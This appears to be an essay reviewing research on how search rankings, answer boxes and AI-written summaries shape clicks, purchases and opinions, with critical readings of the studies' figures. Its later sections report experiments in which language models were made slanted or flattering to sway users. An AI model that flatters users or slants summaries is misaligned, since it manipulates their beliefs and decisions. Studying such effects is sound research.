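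When a participant searched on Google, the extension hid the page, applied a randomly chosen arrangement of the results, and then revealed the page. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. One arrangement left the page unchanged. Three swapped two ordinary results: the first and second, the first and third, or the second and third. The remaining three all hid shopping boxes. Some of these also hid the advertisements at the top, and one also swapped the first two results. If a participant repeated a search, the extension used the same arrangement, so that reloading the page would not expose the experiment.

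Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people made about 57,000 clicks with the extension running. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues discarded clicks from each person's first four days, when participants might still have been conscious of taking part, and clicks on pages the extension could not read reliably. That left 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the websites visited.

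Google's first result received 43% of clicks in its usual position and 24% when the extension moved it down one, a fall of 44% (the paper's introduction gives 42%). Moving it down two positions cut its share by 27 percentage points, more than half. Google's second result lost 39% of its clicks when the extension moved it to third.

In every arrangement, the first result received the most clicks. Quality still mattered, because the result Google had originally ranked first got more clicks in the top position than its second or third result did there. The ranking was therefore informative, and people had some reason to follow it, but the same result lost nearly half its clicks when it moved a few centimetres down the screen.

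Under the simple examination model, a fall from 43% to 24% would mean that people look at the second position only 56% as often as the first, but the Cornell students looked at both about equally. Screens and habits have changed since 2005, but the simple model probably leaves something out. Trust in the ranking could make a result more attractive when it is first. Competition between results also matters, because a searcher who finds what she needs in the new first result has no reason to click the second.

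Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also measured the effect of other material that draws attention away from the ordinary results. They could not insert advertisements or shopping boxes, so they compared pages where the extension had hidden this material with pages that still showed it. The figures below cover only searches for which Google would normally show a shopping box.

| What happened to the page | Fall in clicks on Google's first ordinary result |
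|---|---|
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Advertisements and shopping box added | 44% |
| Shopping box added, result moved down one place | 53% |
| Advertisements and shopping box added, result moved down one place | 66% |

The 66% figure is not typical, since such searches made up only 3.2% of the total. It describes what can happen to a shop or a price-comparison site when Google demotes it and fills the space above it.

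The experiment's main weakness is its sample. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited 85 volunteers, in person or by email, from people they trusted, and this group may not search like the public. The effect looked even larger on Bing, but that result rests on only about 600 searches. Because the extension sent data only when someone clicked, the percentages also leave out searches that ended without a click. The size of the effect has some outside support from the European Commission, which reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom in its case against Google's shopping service.

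The researchers also kept the changes small, because participants might have lost confidence in Google if the tenth result had kept appearing first, and their later searches would then have been poor evidence of normal behaviour. The experiment therefore did not measure the effect of a drop from first to tenth, although the loss would presumably be greater. It also did not test the effect of a written answer above the links, which many searchers now see.

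Position seemed to matter more when Google reported more matching pages. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suspect that the top results for such searches are closer in quality, so their order has more influence on which one people choose. They did not randomise the number of matches, so this explanation is plausible but not established. If it is right, rankings have the most influence when searchers have the least reason to prefer one result, which is also when following the order sacrifices the least relevance. The choice can still have serious consequences, because two pages that are equally relevant to a question about knees can recommend opposite treatments.

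### From the click to the purchase

Clicking a link doesn't commit anyone to a choice, so a change in clicks need not change the final decision. Researchers can test whether it does using hotel booking records, which contain both clicks and purchases.

The travel site Expedia released data on hotel searches from 2012 and 2013. For about 30% of the searches, it had listed the hotels in random order. Expedia lost some bookings this way, but it gained data that its existing ranking had not distorted and that it could use to improve that ranking. The data contained errors, including rooms priced at more than $19 million a night, and Ursu kept about 4.5 million of the 9.9 million observations after cleaning the data.

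Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, found that when hotels were listed in random order, a hotel's position affected whether people clicked on it but not whether they booked it once they had clicked.

Position affects purchases even when it changes only how many people click. Suppose 20% of travellers click a hotel in first place, 10% click the same hotel in tenth, and 5% of those who click then book in either case. The hotel gets 10 bookings per 1,000 travellers in first place and 5 in tenth, so the higher position doubles its sales because twice as many travellers click it. INFORMS's *Do we really buy those ‘Top-Rated’ deals when we shop online?* (2018), the publisher's summary of the study, answers both "yes" and "no" to the question of whether rankings help products to sell.

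Random ordering makes the hotels comparable across positions, but the people who click on them may still differ. Someone who scrolls to the twentieth hotel may be more determined to book a room than someone who clicks near the top. If so, equal booking rates could hide a small advantage for hotels at the top, since they would be achieving the same rate with less committed visitors.

Ursu also estimated the position effect in money, at an average of $1.92. Earlier estimates made without randomised rankings were higher, which again suggests that they partly reflected the hotels' quality rather than their position.

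Ursu concludes that rankings reduce the effort of searching but do not change what people expect of a hotel or how much they value it. The evidence comes partly from cases where Expedia inserted an offer that concealed the hotel's name, which pushed the hotels below it down the page without changing their relative order. This conclusion differs from what Joachims and Glick found for web search. The tasks may explain the difference, because a hotel listing shows a price, a star rating and review scores, so the traveller has less need to treat rank as a sign of quality than someone looking at a title and two lines of text.

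The Expedia data remain useful because large public sets of randomised rankings are scarce. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025), which proposes a new design for experiments in online marketplaces, uses them in its simulations.

How far the hotel result extends to other decisions depends on what people can judge after they click. A traveller knows roughly what she wants before she searches, so she can weigh a hotel's price and location against that. A patient reading about knee surgery is still trying to find out what she should want, so she has less to check the page against. If she reads that page instead of one on exercises because of its position, she may judge the next page by what the first led her to believe.

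## How slanted search rankings change opinions and choices

Moving a page up a list of search results brings it more readers, but they may not believe what they read. To test this, researchers show people results ranked to favour one side and record their opinions before and after. The resulting shift in undecided people's opinions or votes is called the search engine manipulation effect. Epstein and Robertson (2015) named it in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, which reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India.

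### The standard experiment

Epstein and Robertson needed voters who had not made up their minds, so they asked Americans about an election that few of them had followed: the 2010 contest between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott to be prime minister of Australia. The first three experiments each had 102 participants from the San Diego area. Epstein (2023), in *America's Digital Shield*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that reprints the 2015 paper, describes a procedure that his later experiments also follow:

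1. Participants read a short, neutral biography of each candidate. They rate both candidates and say which one they would vote for.
2. They then have up to 15 minutes to learn more with Kadoodle, a mock search engine that looks like Google. It offers 30 results, six to a page, which lead to copies of real web pages.
3. The order of the results depends on the group to which the researchers have randomly assigned each person. One group sees the pages most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last. A second group sees the reverse. In the control group the two sides alternate.
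4. Participants answer the same questions again, and say whether anything about the search results bothered them.

Everyone can open all 30 pages, so only the order differs between groups. Independent raters judge beforehand which candidate each page favours.

In the first experiment, 68 people saw slanted search rankings. The number who chose the candidate their ranking favoured rose from 31 before they searched to 46 afterwards.

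### Manipulation power and percentage points

Epstein and Robertson reported this result as a 48.4% increase, because 15 more people is 48.4% of the original 31. They call the measure "vote manipulation power", and later papers shorten it to manipulation power. If x people choose the favoured side before the search and x′ choose it afterwards,

manipulation power = (x′ − x) ÷ x

The 15 people were also 22% of the 68 who saw a slanted ranking, so support for the favoured candidate rose by 22 percentage points. Both figures are correct, but manipulation power depends heavily on how many supporters the candidate had at the start. If only 10 of the 68 had supported the candidate at the start, the same gain of 15 would have given a manipulation power of 150%.

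In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) applied the method to three questions outside elections: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. They recruited 1,137 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and excluded anyone who reported strong beliefs about the topic. Among the 246 people who saw a slanted ranking about artificial intelligence, the number choosing the view it favoured rose from 124 to 155. This was a 25% increase in the number of people, but a 12.6 percentage point increase in their share of the group, from 50.4% to 63.0%.

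The table converts all eight results in the same way. It counts only people who saw a slanted ranking.

| Experiment | People | Chose favoured side before | Chose it after | Manipulation power | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian election, San Diego, no mask | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| Same, light mask | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 |
| Same, stronger mask | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 |
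| Australian election, US online sample | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
| Indian election, Indian voters | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 |
| Artificial intelligence | 246 | 124 | 155 | 25.0% | 12.6 |
| Fracking | 286 | 136 | 178 | 30.9% | 14.7 |
| Sexual orientation | 252 | 135 | 159 | 17.8% | 9.5 |

Some participants would have changed their minds after reading the pages in any order. In the large American sample, support for Gillard rose from 333 to 377 among the 700 people who saw alternating results. Such a drift raises the favoured candidate's gain in the group whose ranking favoured Gillard and lowers it by about as much in the group whose ranking favoured Abbott, so it largely cancels out when the researchers combine the two groups.

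After the search, 70% of people who saw the pro-Gillard order chose her, compared with 54% of those who saw alternating results and 33% of those who saw the pro-Abbott order. Compared with alternating results, the pro-Gillard order raised her share by about 16 percentage points and the pro-Abbott order lowered it by about 21, which are large effects for a search that lasted about five minutes on average.

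Epstein's group has obtained similar figures several times. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018) ran three more experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. They found a shift of 39.0% and also tested designs meant to reduce it. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* mainly concerns answer boxes, but 208 of its participants used the mock search engine without one, and manipulation power in that group was 44.1%.

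The three non-election samples all date from March 2016. Epstein and Li argue that search engines have changed little since then, but their claim is harder to accept now that many searchers see a written answer above the links.

### A test during an election

Most voters know more about the candidates in their own country than the San Diego participants knew about Gillard and Abbott. Epstein and Robertson therefore ran their fifth experiment during India's 2014 parliamentary election, with 2,150 undecided, English-speaking Indians who had not yet voted. Each person saw a ranking that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, and no group saw a neutral ranking. The Indian participants rated their familiarity with the three men at about 8 out of 10, whereas earlier participants had rated their familiarity with the Australian candidates at less than 2.

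In the Indian experiment, support for the favoured candidate rose from 33.9% to 37.4%, about a fifth of the shift in the large American sample. The researchers thought their limited knowledge of Indian politics had weakened the rankings, and partway through they adjusted the order on a local consultant's advice. Manipulation power was 9.5% before the change and 12.3% after. The margins of error overlap, so the adjustment may have made no difference.

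Epstein and Robertson also give a figure of 19.8% for India, which they reached by excluding 56 people who had shifted away from the candidate the ranking favoured. Another 133 people had shifted towards that candidate, for a net gain of 77, so excluding only those who left was bound to raise the result. They justify the exclusion by saying that a company manipulating an election would not send slanted rankings to people likely to resist them. But the company would have to identify those people in advance, and some of the 56 may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the ranking. A similar exclusion produced the 24.5% figure that helps to support the paper's estimate that at least 20% "should be relatively easy to achieve in real elections".

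The effect "as high as 80%" often quoted from this research comes from moderate Republicans in the large American sample. In India the highest figure was 72.7%, for unemployed men from Kerala, and among conservative women the ranking seemed to backfire slightly. Epstein and Robertson looked at many overlapping groups, which they call "somewhat arbitrary", and the most extreme of many small groups will usually look dramatic partly by chance. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the series, describes the 2015 experiments as shifting the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters". That treats manipulation power as a share of all the voters, but in India the net share who moved was under 4%.

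### Masking

In the first experiment, the slanted rankings put all the pages favouring one candidate at the top, and a quarter of the people who saw them showed signs of noticing. Epstein and Robertson then tried masking, which means placing an opposing result near the top to hide the slant. They swapped the results in positions 4 and 27 in the second experiment, and those in positions 3 and 28 in the third. Five of the six results on the first page still favoured the same candidate, but the share of people who showed no awareness of the slant rose from 75% to 85% with the first swap and to 100% with the second. The second swap also hid the slant from 91.4% of the large American sample, and according to the paper, 99.5% of the Indian participants missed the slant in their rankings.

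These percentages probably overstate how well masking works. To avoid suggesting bias to participants, the researchers asked only whether anything had "bothered" them, and counted as aware only those who then described a bias. Someone who noticed the slant but didn't mind it would count as unaware. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that they probably missed some people who noticed. Even with this question, between 29% and 50% of participants in Epstein and Li's three experiments, which used no mask, reported noticing a bias.

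Noticing the bias did not seem to protect people. In the large American sample, manipulation power was 45.0% among the 120 people who noticed and 36.3% among the 1,280 who didn't. Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust search rankings so much that they take a visible slant as confirmation that the favoured candidate is better. But the difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers did not randomly assign who would notice. People who read more of the slanted pages had more opportunity both to notice the bias and to be influenced by it.

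### Health decisions

A preference between two politicians has no correct answer, so we can't tell from a shift in votes whether people ended up worse informed. Medical questions allow a stricter test. *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* (Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues, 2017) opens with the case of Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old Chinese student with synovial sarcoma, a cancer. His family reportedly spent 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, on an experimental treatment at a hospital he had found through the search engine Baidu, apparently from an advertisement. The treatment did not help, and he died in April 2016.

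Pogacar and colleagues asked 60 people, mostly university students, whether each of ten treatments worked. One was cinnamon for diabetes. Participants could answer that the treatment helps, that it does not help, or that the evidence is inconclusive. The researchers took the correct answers from Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of clinical evidence, and chose five treatments that help and five that don't.

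Participants answered without search results for two of the ten treatments. For each of the others, they saw a page of ten results, with either eight correct and two incorrect or the reverse. They gave the right answer 43% of the time without results, 65% of the time with mostly correct results, and 23% of the time with mostly incorrect ones. "Inconclusive" always counted as wrong, so some of the errors reflected caution. Even so, participants did markedly worse with mostly incorrect results than with none.

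These participants had no way of knowing that someone had chosen the results to favour one answer. People who said they knew more about a treatment beforehand were less affected by incorrect information.

Allam, Schulz and Nakamoto (2014), in *The Impact of Search Engine Selection and Sorting Criteria on Vaccination Beliefs*, let participants spend ten minutes typing any queries they liked about vaccination, but controlled which websites the search engine could return. A pilot with 39 students compared ordinary Google with two altered versions, one limited to reputable health sites and the other to 88 sites opposed to vaccination. Only the students with the reputable sites gained knowledge. Those with the anti-vaccination sites became more worried about side effects and more inclined to think that vaccines do more harm than good. But most of the 15 attitude measures did not change significantly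 in any group, so the pilot is weak evidence by itself.

The main experiment had 197 participants, recruited online. Some used ordinary Google, and the others saw pages on which 0, 4, 6, 8 or 10 of every 10 results opposed vaccination. As that number rose, participants knew less about vaccines, feared side effects more and saw fewer benefits.

However, fear did not rise in proportion to the number of opposing results. People who saw four opposing results in ten were about as fearful as people who saw only opposing results, and both groups were more fearful than people who saw none. This is probably because the software put all four at the top of the page. They made up 40% of the list but 52% of the pages this group opened. The experiment therefore changed the order of the results as well as the mix. The ordinary Google of 2012 also left people more fearful than the version limited to reputable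 sites.

Participants could click a button to like or dislike a page. About 83% of their ratings of the reputable pages were favourable, compared with 65% for the anti-vaccination pages. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but mostly approved of both.

### Order or exposure

A slanted ranking could change someone's opinion in two ways. She may read more pages from one side because those pages are at the top, which psychologists call an exposure effect. Or she may give more weight to higher-ranked pages even when she has read both sides equally, which is an order effect. If exposure is responsible, fixing the ranking requires a mixture of views on the first page of results, but their exact order is less important.

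Epstein's experiments can't separate the two, because the six results on the first page came almost entirely from one side. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, people who saw no answer box opened just over four results on average. Someone who opened the first four in an unmasked ranking would have read only the case for one candidate.

Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to isolate the order effect in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They recruited people with mild views on one of five debated topics, such as whether zoos should exist, and showed them ten results with equal numbers for and against. The lists differed only in how strongly they ranked one side above the other. The researchers published their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, so they could not choose the most flattering analysis afterwards.

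Most participants changed their attitudes after reading, but the change did not differ between the rankings. In an unplanned analysis, Draws and colleagues found signs that people moved towards the majority view among the results they examined. This favours exposure over ranking order as the explanation, although unplanned analyses are less reliable, and failing to find an order effect does not prove there is none.

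Epstein and colleagues instead attribute the effect largely to order. The two explanations mostly agree if order matters mainly because it determines what people read. When 30 results are spread over five pages, putting one side first keeps the other out of sight, but readers can easily reach both sides when ten balanced results are on one page.

The medical experiment's results were in the same direction. Pogacar and colleagues also varied whether the first correct result came first or third. On pages with mostly correct results, accuracy was 70% when a correct result came first and 59% when the top two were wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. The overall mix of correct and incorrect results had a much clearer effect.

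Abualsaud and Smucker (2019), in *Exposure and Order Effects of Misinformation on Health Search Decisions*, analysed those participants' click records. People who spent more of their time on correct information made better decisions. The last page they opened also predicted their answer better than the first. Among those who saw mostly incorrect results, 41% answered correctly if the last page they opened was correct and 18% if it was not. For the first page opened, the figures were 29% and 21%. If this is an order effect, it favours the page people read last, the opposite of the effect expected if the top result carried extra weight. But people may instead keep looking until they find a page that agrees with what they already think, and then stop. Abualsaud and Smucker could not check this because nobody had asked the participants what they believed beforehand.

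A ranking can steer people only if they concentrate on the top results. Epstein and Li think everyday searches train them to do so. They argue that most searches are for simple facts and that the right answer almost always comes first. People are rewarded each time they click it, and they carry the habit over to questions that have no single right answer, such as whether fracking is safe. Epstein and Li estimate that about 86% of searches are factual, but this figure is rough because it comes from a list of the 100 most common search terms, many of which, such as "news", are just ways of reaching a website.

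Epstein's group tested the idea with 551 American voters. They first used the mock search engine to answer five factual questions, such as naming the capital of Lesotho. For some, the answer was always in the top result. For the rest, it could be in any of the twelve positions except the first two. Everyone then did the standard experiment, this time with the 2015 British election. Manipulation power was 34.6% among people who had always found the answer at the top and 17.1% among those who had to look further down.

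The result fits the explanation, but the comparison is flawed because it excludes anyone who got a factual question wrong. This removed 18% of the first group and 58% of the second, where the answers were harder to find. Those who remained in the second group may have been unusually persistent searchers who would have read further down any list. They spent more than twice as long as the others on web pages listed after the first page of results, so they probably also saw more of the opposing case.

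### From the laboratory to an election

Epstein has drawn sweeping conclusions about real elections from these experiments. In his Senate testimony, he said that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016 and could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million in 2024. In an essay for ProMarket, he wrote that Google had probably been deciding more than 25% of the world's national elections for several years.

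*Search Engine Agendas*, a Communications of the ACM news article about the 2015 experiments, reports that a Google spokeswoman called the idea that the company might try to influence elections a "conspiracy theory" and cited a statement that it had never re-ranked results to manipulate users' feelings. According to the article, Epstein admitted at the time that there was no evidence that any search company had tried. He has since cited results collected from volunteers' computers as evidence that it happens. Audits can test whether real results are slanted, but even if they proved a slant, we would not know how many votes it moved. We could estimate that from the laboratory effect only if it carried over to real voters, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does so at full strength.

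Participants in the election experiments did not choose what to search for. Real voters type their own queries, and supporters of different candidates may ask different questions and get different results. Allam's participants chose their own queries and the slant still affected them, but the researchers had made sure that the available websites were slanted whatever the participants typed.

People also choose among the results they get. Robertson, who had worked with Epstein on the 2015 experiments, later studied this with other colleagues in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (2023). They compared what Google showed American volunteers around the 2018 and 2020 elections with what the volunteers went on to read. In both periods, the news sources people chose were more partisan and less reliable than those in their search results. The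 study did not measure changes in opinion, so it doesn't contradict the experiments. But it suggests that people's own preferences strongly influence what they read in ordinary life, whereas the standard experiment recruits people with hardly any preferences on the subject.

Epstein and Robertson reply that undecided people settle close elections. That is fair, but the headline figures still apply to only a small part of the electorate. In the large American sample, manipulation power was also lower among the few people who said they knew the Australian candidates well (19.3%) than among those who knew little about them (38.7%).

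Participants also had no other source of information during the experiment, while voters have television, newspapers and relatives. Epstein and Robertson answer that a candidate can respond to a rival's advertisement with another advertisement, but nobody can respond to a ranking when one company controls most searches. Even if a candidate cannot counter the ranking itself, she can still reach the same voters in other ways. The Indian test is the best available evidence on this point because it took place in the middle of a campaign, and it produced by far the smallest shift. The two elections differed in other respects, including the number of candidates, so competing information may not account for the whole drop.

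The experiments also measured opinions minutes after a single search. Epstein and Robertson concede that the change might last only hours, but they expect that weeks of similar results would strengthen it. A later paper from Epstein's group, *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, reports that repeated exposure to similarly slanted content can shift opinions by increasing amounts. However, voters in a real campaign are also repeatedly exposed to the other side.

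If all these doubts are set aside, the Indian result allows a rough estimate of how far rankings could shift an election. In one example, Epstein and Robertson suppose that 60% of voters are online and 10% are undecided, so the ranking can reach 6% of the electorate. If it moves 3.6 in every 100 of those voters, about 0.2% of all voters change sides. Each change can take a vote from one candidate and give it to another, so the gap between the two moves by at most about 0.4 percentage points. Epstein and Robertson arrive at 1.2 points by assuming a manipulation power of 20%. A shift of 0.4 points would still have been enough to reverse the Australian election of 2010, which they say was decided by 0.24%, but few elections are that close.

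The claim about 25% of national elections seems to have a similar origin. According to the 2015 paper, nearly 25% of these elections are won by margins under 3%. Someone who slanted search rankings could tip elections that close if the effect were strong enough, but the figure is not evidence that a search engine has tipped any of them.

The experiments are probably a better guide to how the patient with the injured knee will decide. She may start out knowing almost nothing about the treatments, search only once or twice, and decide soon afterwards. No campaign is trying to persuade her to choose exercises. Her doctor may correct a mistaken impression, but only if she mentions what she has read.

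## When the system writes the answer

Someone who opens a page from a ranked list reads what the page's author wrote, while someone who reads an AI summary reads the system's own text. The system still selects sources, but it also determines which of their claims to repeat, how to word them, and how certain to make them sound.

A confident tone can mislead even when a summary gets the balance of the evidence right. The ten trials on the patient's knee injury split six to four in favor of exercises, so describing exercises as "clearly" better would make the evidence seem more certain than it is.

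A list can mislead her too, but if she opens two pages that contradict each other, she at least learns that there is a dispute. A summary can also mention the dispute, but if it doesn't, she may never find out about it unless she reads the sources.

### Answer boxes and voice assistants

Search engines offered single answers before they used AI to write summaries. Google began placing answer boxes above its results in 2014, and voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa read out one reply with no list. In 2022 Epstein's group tested both in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, which reports three experiments with 1,736 Americans. The method was much the same as in the group's work on search rankings, and the candidates were again Australian.

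In the first experiment, everyone saw a slanted list of results, and about half also saw an answer box openly favouring the same candidate. One box began by calling Julia Gillard "the better candidate". In the second experiment, the list alternated between the candidates, so that only the box was slanted.

The third experiment used a simulated voice assistant and the candidates from Australia's 2019 election, Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten. Participants chose questions from a list of ten and heard the answers. Each answer had two versions, which were nearly identical except that the candidates' names were swapped. In one version, Morrison wanted a stronger relationship with the United States and Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China. In the other, their positions were reversed.

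The table gives the manipulation power in each group. The last column converts it to percentage points by assuming that half of each group chose that side at the start. This should be roughly true because the researchers assigned people to the two sides at random.

| What people saw or heard | People | Manipulation power | Approximate percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted list | 208 | 44.1% | 22 |
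| Slanted list and slanted box | 213 | 48.7% | 24 |
| Balanced list and slanted box | 119 | 38.6% | 19 |
| One slanted spoken answer | 142 | 43.8% | 22 |
| Four slanted spoken answers | 153 | 59.5% | 30 |
| Six slanted spoken answers | 145 | 65.8% | 33 |

Adding a box to an already slanted list increased the effect only slightly, and the increase could be due to chance. On an 11-point preference scale, participants moved about 2 points towards the favoured candidate after using a slanted list, but only 0.9 points after seeing a slanted box above a balanced list. This suggests that the box was less powerful than a slanted list, although the two seemed almost equal on the coarser measure. The box also had no significant effect on how much participants liked or trusted the candidates. It may mainly have swayed people who were close to indifferent.

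These results allow the most direct comparison between single answers and ranked lists, because the measure and the candidates were the same. But the slanted list and the box above a balanced list were tested in separate experiments, and the second experiment was small.

The voice results are harder to interpret. A single spoken answer had about as much effect as a slanted list of 30 results, but the two versions of an answer could not both be true, and participants could not check either. The experiment therefore measured how people respond to invented claims, while the concern about summaries is often that they present true claims selectively.

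### One set of results, two summaries

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock search results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone with the same topic saw the same twelve results in random order, of which four described benefits, four harms, and four were neutral. One group saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word summary that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written from the text of the results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

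All the information in the summary was also in the twelve results below it, but the summary still changed people's attitudes. On a six-point scale, summaries of the benefits made attitudes about 0.38 points more favourable than in the group with no summary, and summaries of the harms made them about 0.40 points less favourable. The two summary groups therefore differed by nearly 0.8 points on average, although both had the same evidence on the screen.

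Each shift was about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. That would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 60% of it. The effect is modest, but participants saw the page only once, and half of them finished the whole study in under five minutes.

Changes in what people planned to do were less consistent. Summaries of the harms, but not of the benefits, significantly changed people's intentions, such as whether they would drink raw milk, and their views on related policies. The difference between the two kinds of summary was not itself statistically significant, so these results do not show that warnings are more persuasive.

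The summary's presence mattered more than its position. Moving it from the middle of the page to the top had a small additional effect on attitudes and no detectable effect on intentions or policy views.

Draws and colleagues also gave people a balanced set of results, and found no effect from putting one side first. In Xu's study, a one-sided summary above balanced results did have an effect. This suggests that a summary can steer people even when a change of order would not, but the topics and measures differed, so we can't say how much stronger the summary's effect is.

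The main limitation is that participants couldn't open the search results, which had invented web addresses. Anyone who doubted the summary could compare it only with the headlines and short extracts below it. Xu and colleagues also chose the topic, whereas real searchers usually have their own reason for asking.

### Detail and confidence

Summaries can also vary in how much support they give for a claim and how confidently they state it. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied both in an experiment with 304 Americans. Each participant judged 24 statements, half factual claims and half opinions from an online debating forum. For each statement, participants marked their belief on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI response, and could then move the slider again.

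The researchers prepared each response in three tones. The hedged version used phrases such as "I'm not sure", the emphatic version used words such as "undoubtedly", and the plain version used neither. They also varied the amount of detail. Some responses gave one source and one fact, while others gave at least two of each and added statistics.

On average, people moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged response, 15.6 after a plain one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. More detailed responses moved people an estimated 3.7 points further. Plain responses were more likely than hedged ones to make people change sides, but emphatic responses were not.

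An emphatic tone moved beliefs less than a plain one but more than a hedged one, so it is too strong to say that overconfidence backfired. If any tone put people off, it was the hedged one: people shifted away from the AI's position 553 times after hedged responses, compared with 429 times after plain ones and 425 times after emphatic ones.

The language model also used the plain tone by default. Wu and colleagues noticed that its responses expressed no uncertainty unless they asked for it. If other systems write the same way, readers will usually get the most persuasive of the three tones, however strong the evidence is. Hedging may make readers more cautious, but it only helps them if the system hedges when there is reason to.

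Participants misread which side the AI was on in about 10% of cases, so even a short response does not always convey what its designers intended. Participants were also asked to reconsider every belief immediately after reading the response, which may have encouraged them to move the slider more than they would have changed their opinions unprompted.

### Before or after the reviews

On shopping sites, an AI summary often sits above the customer reviews it condenses. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this placement matters with four Amazon products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. The 278 participants first read the seller's description. Half then read an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. After each step, all participants rated the product and how likely they were to buy it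 for a friend.

The researchers rewrote the judgments in Amazon's real summaries to create a positive and a negative version of each. For example, a camera's autofocus was "fast" in one and "slow" in the other. They also chose either four positive or four negative reviews, so the summary and the reviews sometimes disagreed.

Their statistical model implies the following average movements towards the summary on a five-point scale of attitudes to the product:

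| Summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |
| Negative | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |

Negative summaries had much more influence than positive ones, especially when people read them first. One reason may be that everyone had just read the seller's description. If it had already given them a good opinion of the product, a positive summary could add little.

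The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them before or after the summary. When the two conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews. So a shopper who is misled by the summary can still correct her impression by reading the reviews. But everyone in the experiment had to read both, whereas Amazon shows the summary first and she may stop there.

In about 28% of cases, people ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summary even though the summary had changed their rating more. Wang and colleagues call this "unrecognized reliance". The mismatch suggests that people did not always recognise the summary's influence, but they were ranking helpfulness, which is not the same as influence. A shopper might change her mind after reading the summary and then find the reviews more helpful because their specific examples confirmed her new opinion.

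Real summaries are also usually more measured than the edited ones, which praised or criticised nearly every feature, so an ordinary mixed summary probably has an effect smaller than 1.5 points.

### Slant and flattery

Conversational systems can also adjust their manner to please the person asking. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) compared the effects of this flattery with those of slanted information. The researchers chose ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates in order of preference, as the topic because many Americans know little about it. They randomly assigned people to receive information for or against the system, in either a neutral or a highly flattering tone. A chat tool hosted by Syracuse University, which appears to be the one used in the experiment, asks participants to continue the conversation for three to five exchanges.

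Slant strongly affected people's attitudes to ranked-choice voting, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. People who already knew about the voting system were less affected by either, much as people who knew more about a medical treatment were less affected by incorrect search results.

The evidence on trust is contradictory. People who trusted AI more were less influenced by the slanted information about voting, but in Xu's experiment such people were generally more influenced by the summaries. This may be partly because Xu and colleagues asked about trust after participants had seen the page, so people who found the summary convincing may have reported more trust because of it. In the voting study, slant also had more effect on people who believed that machines are generally objective or accurate, which is not quite the same as trusting AI.

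An earlier experiment, *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), found that talking to a politically biased model changed both people's opinions and how they allocated a budget. They moved towards the model's position whichever party they supported. A slanted answer can therefore influence people who start out with opposing views, at least in an experiment. Researchers wrote the slant into these systems, but a sponsor could do the same.

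Flattery does not necessarily make people more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that AI advice made choices less polarised, with a larger effect among people who often used AI outside the experiment. Participants showed no preference for more flattering advice.

### What happens to the sources

All of these experiments controlled what people read. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a field experiment on what people do when a summary appears in their own searches. The 1,065 participants, all Americans who used Google on desktop computers, installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension removed Google's AI summaries, called AI Overviews, for 374 of them and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The remaining 295 went to AI Mode,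 Google's conversational search, whenever they searched.

Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. The figures below cover only those searches, including the ones where the extension hid the summary.

| Outcome | Summary hidden | Summary shown |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on unpaid links to outside websites, per search | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Searches with no such click | 54% | 72% |

The summaries reduced clicks by 38%. On searches where Google produced no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, as we would expect if the summaries caused the difference. People did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, a revision of the paper puts the fall slightly higher, at 39.8%. In that version, the effect was clear when people were looking for information, but not when they were trying to reach a particular website or buy something.

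The loss came almost entirely from searches with the summary at the top of the page, where clicks fell from 0.60 to 0.32. Summaries lower down had no effect. But Google decides where to put each summary, so this difference may partly reflect the kinds of questions people were asking.

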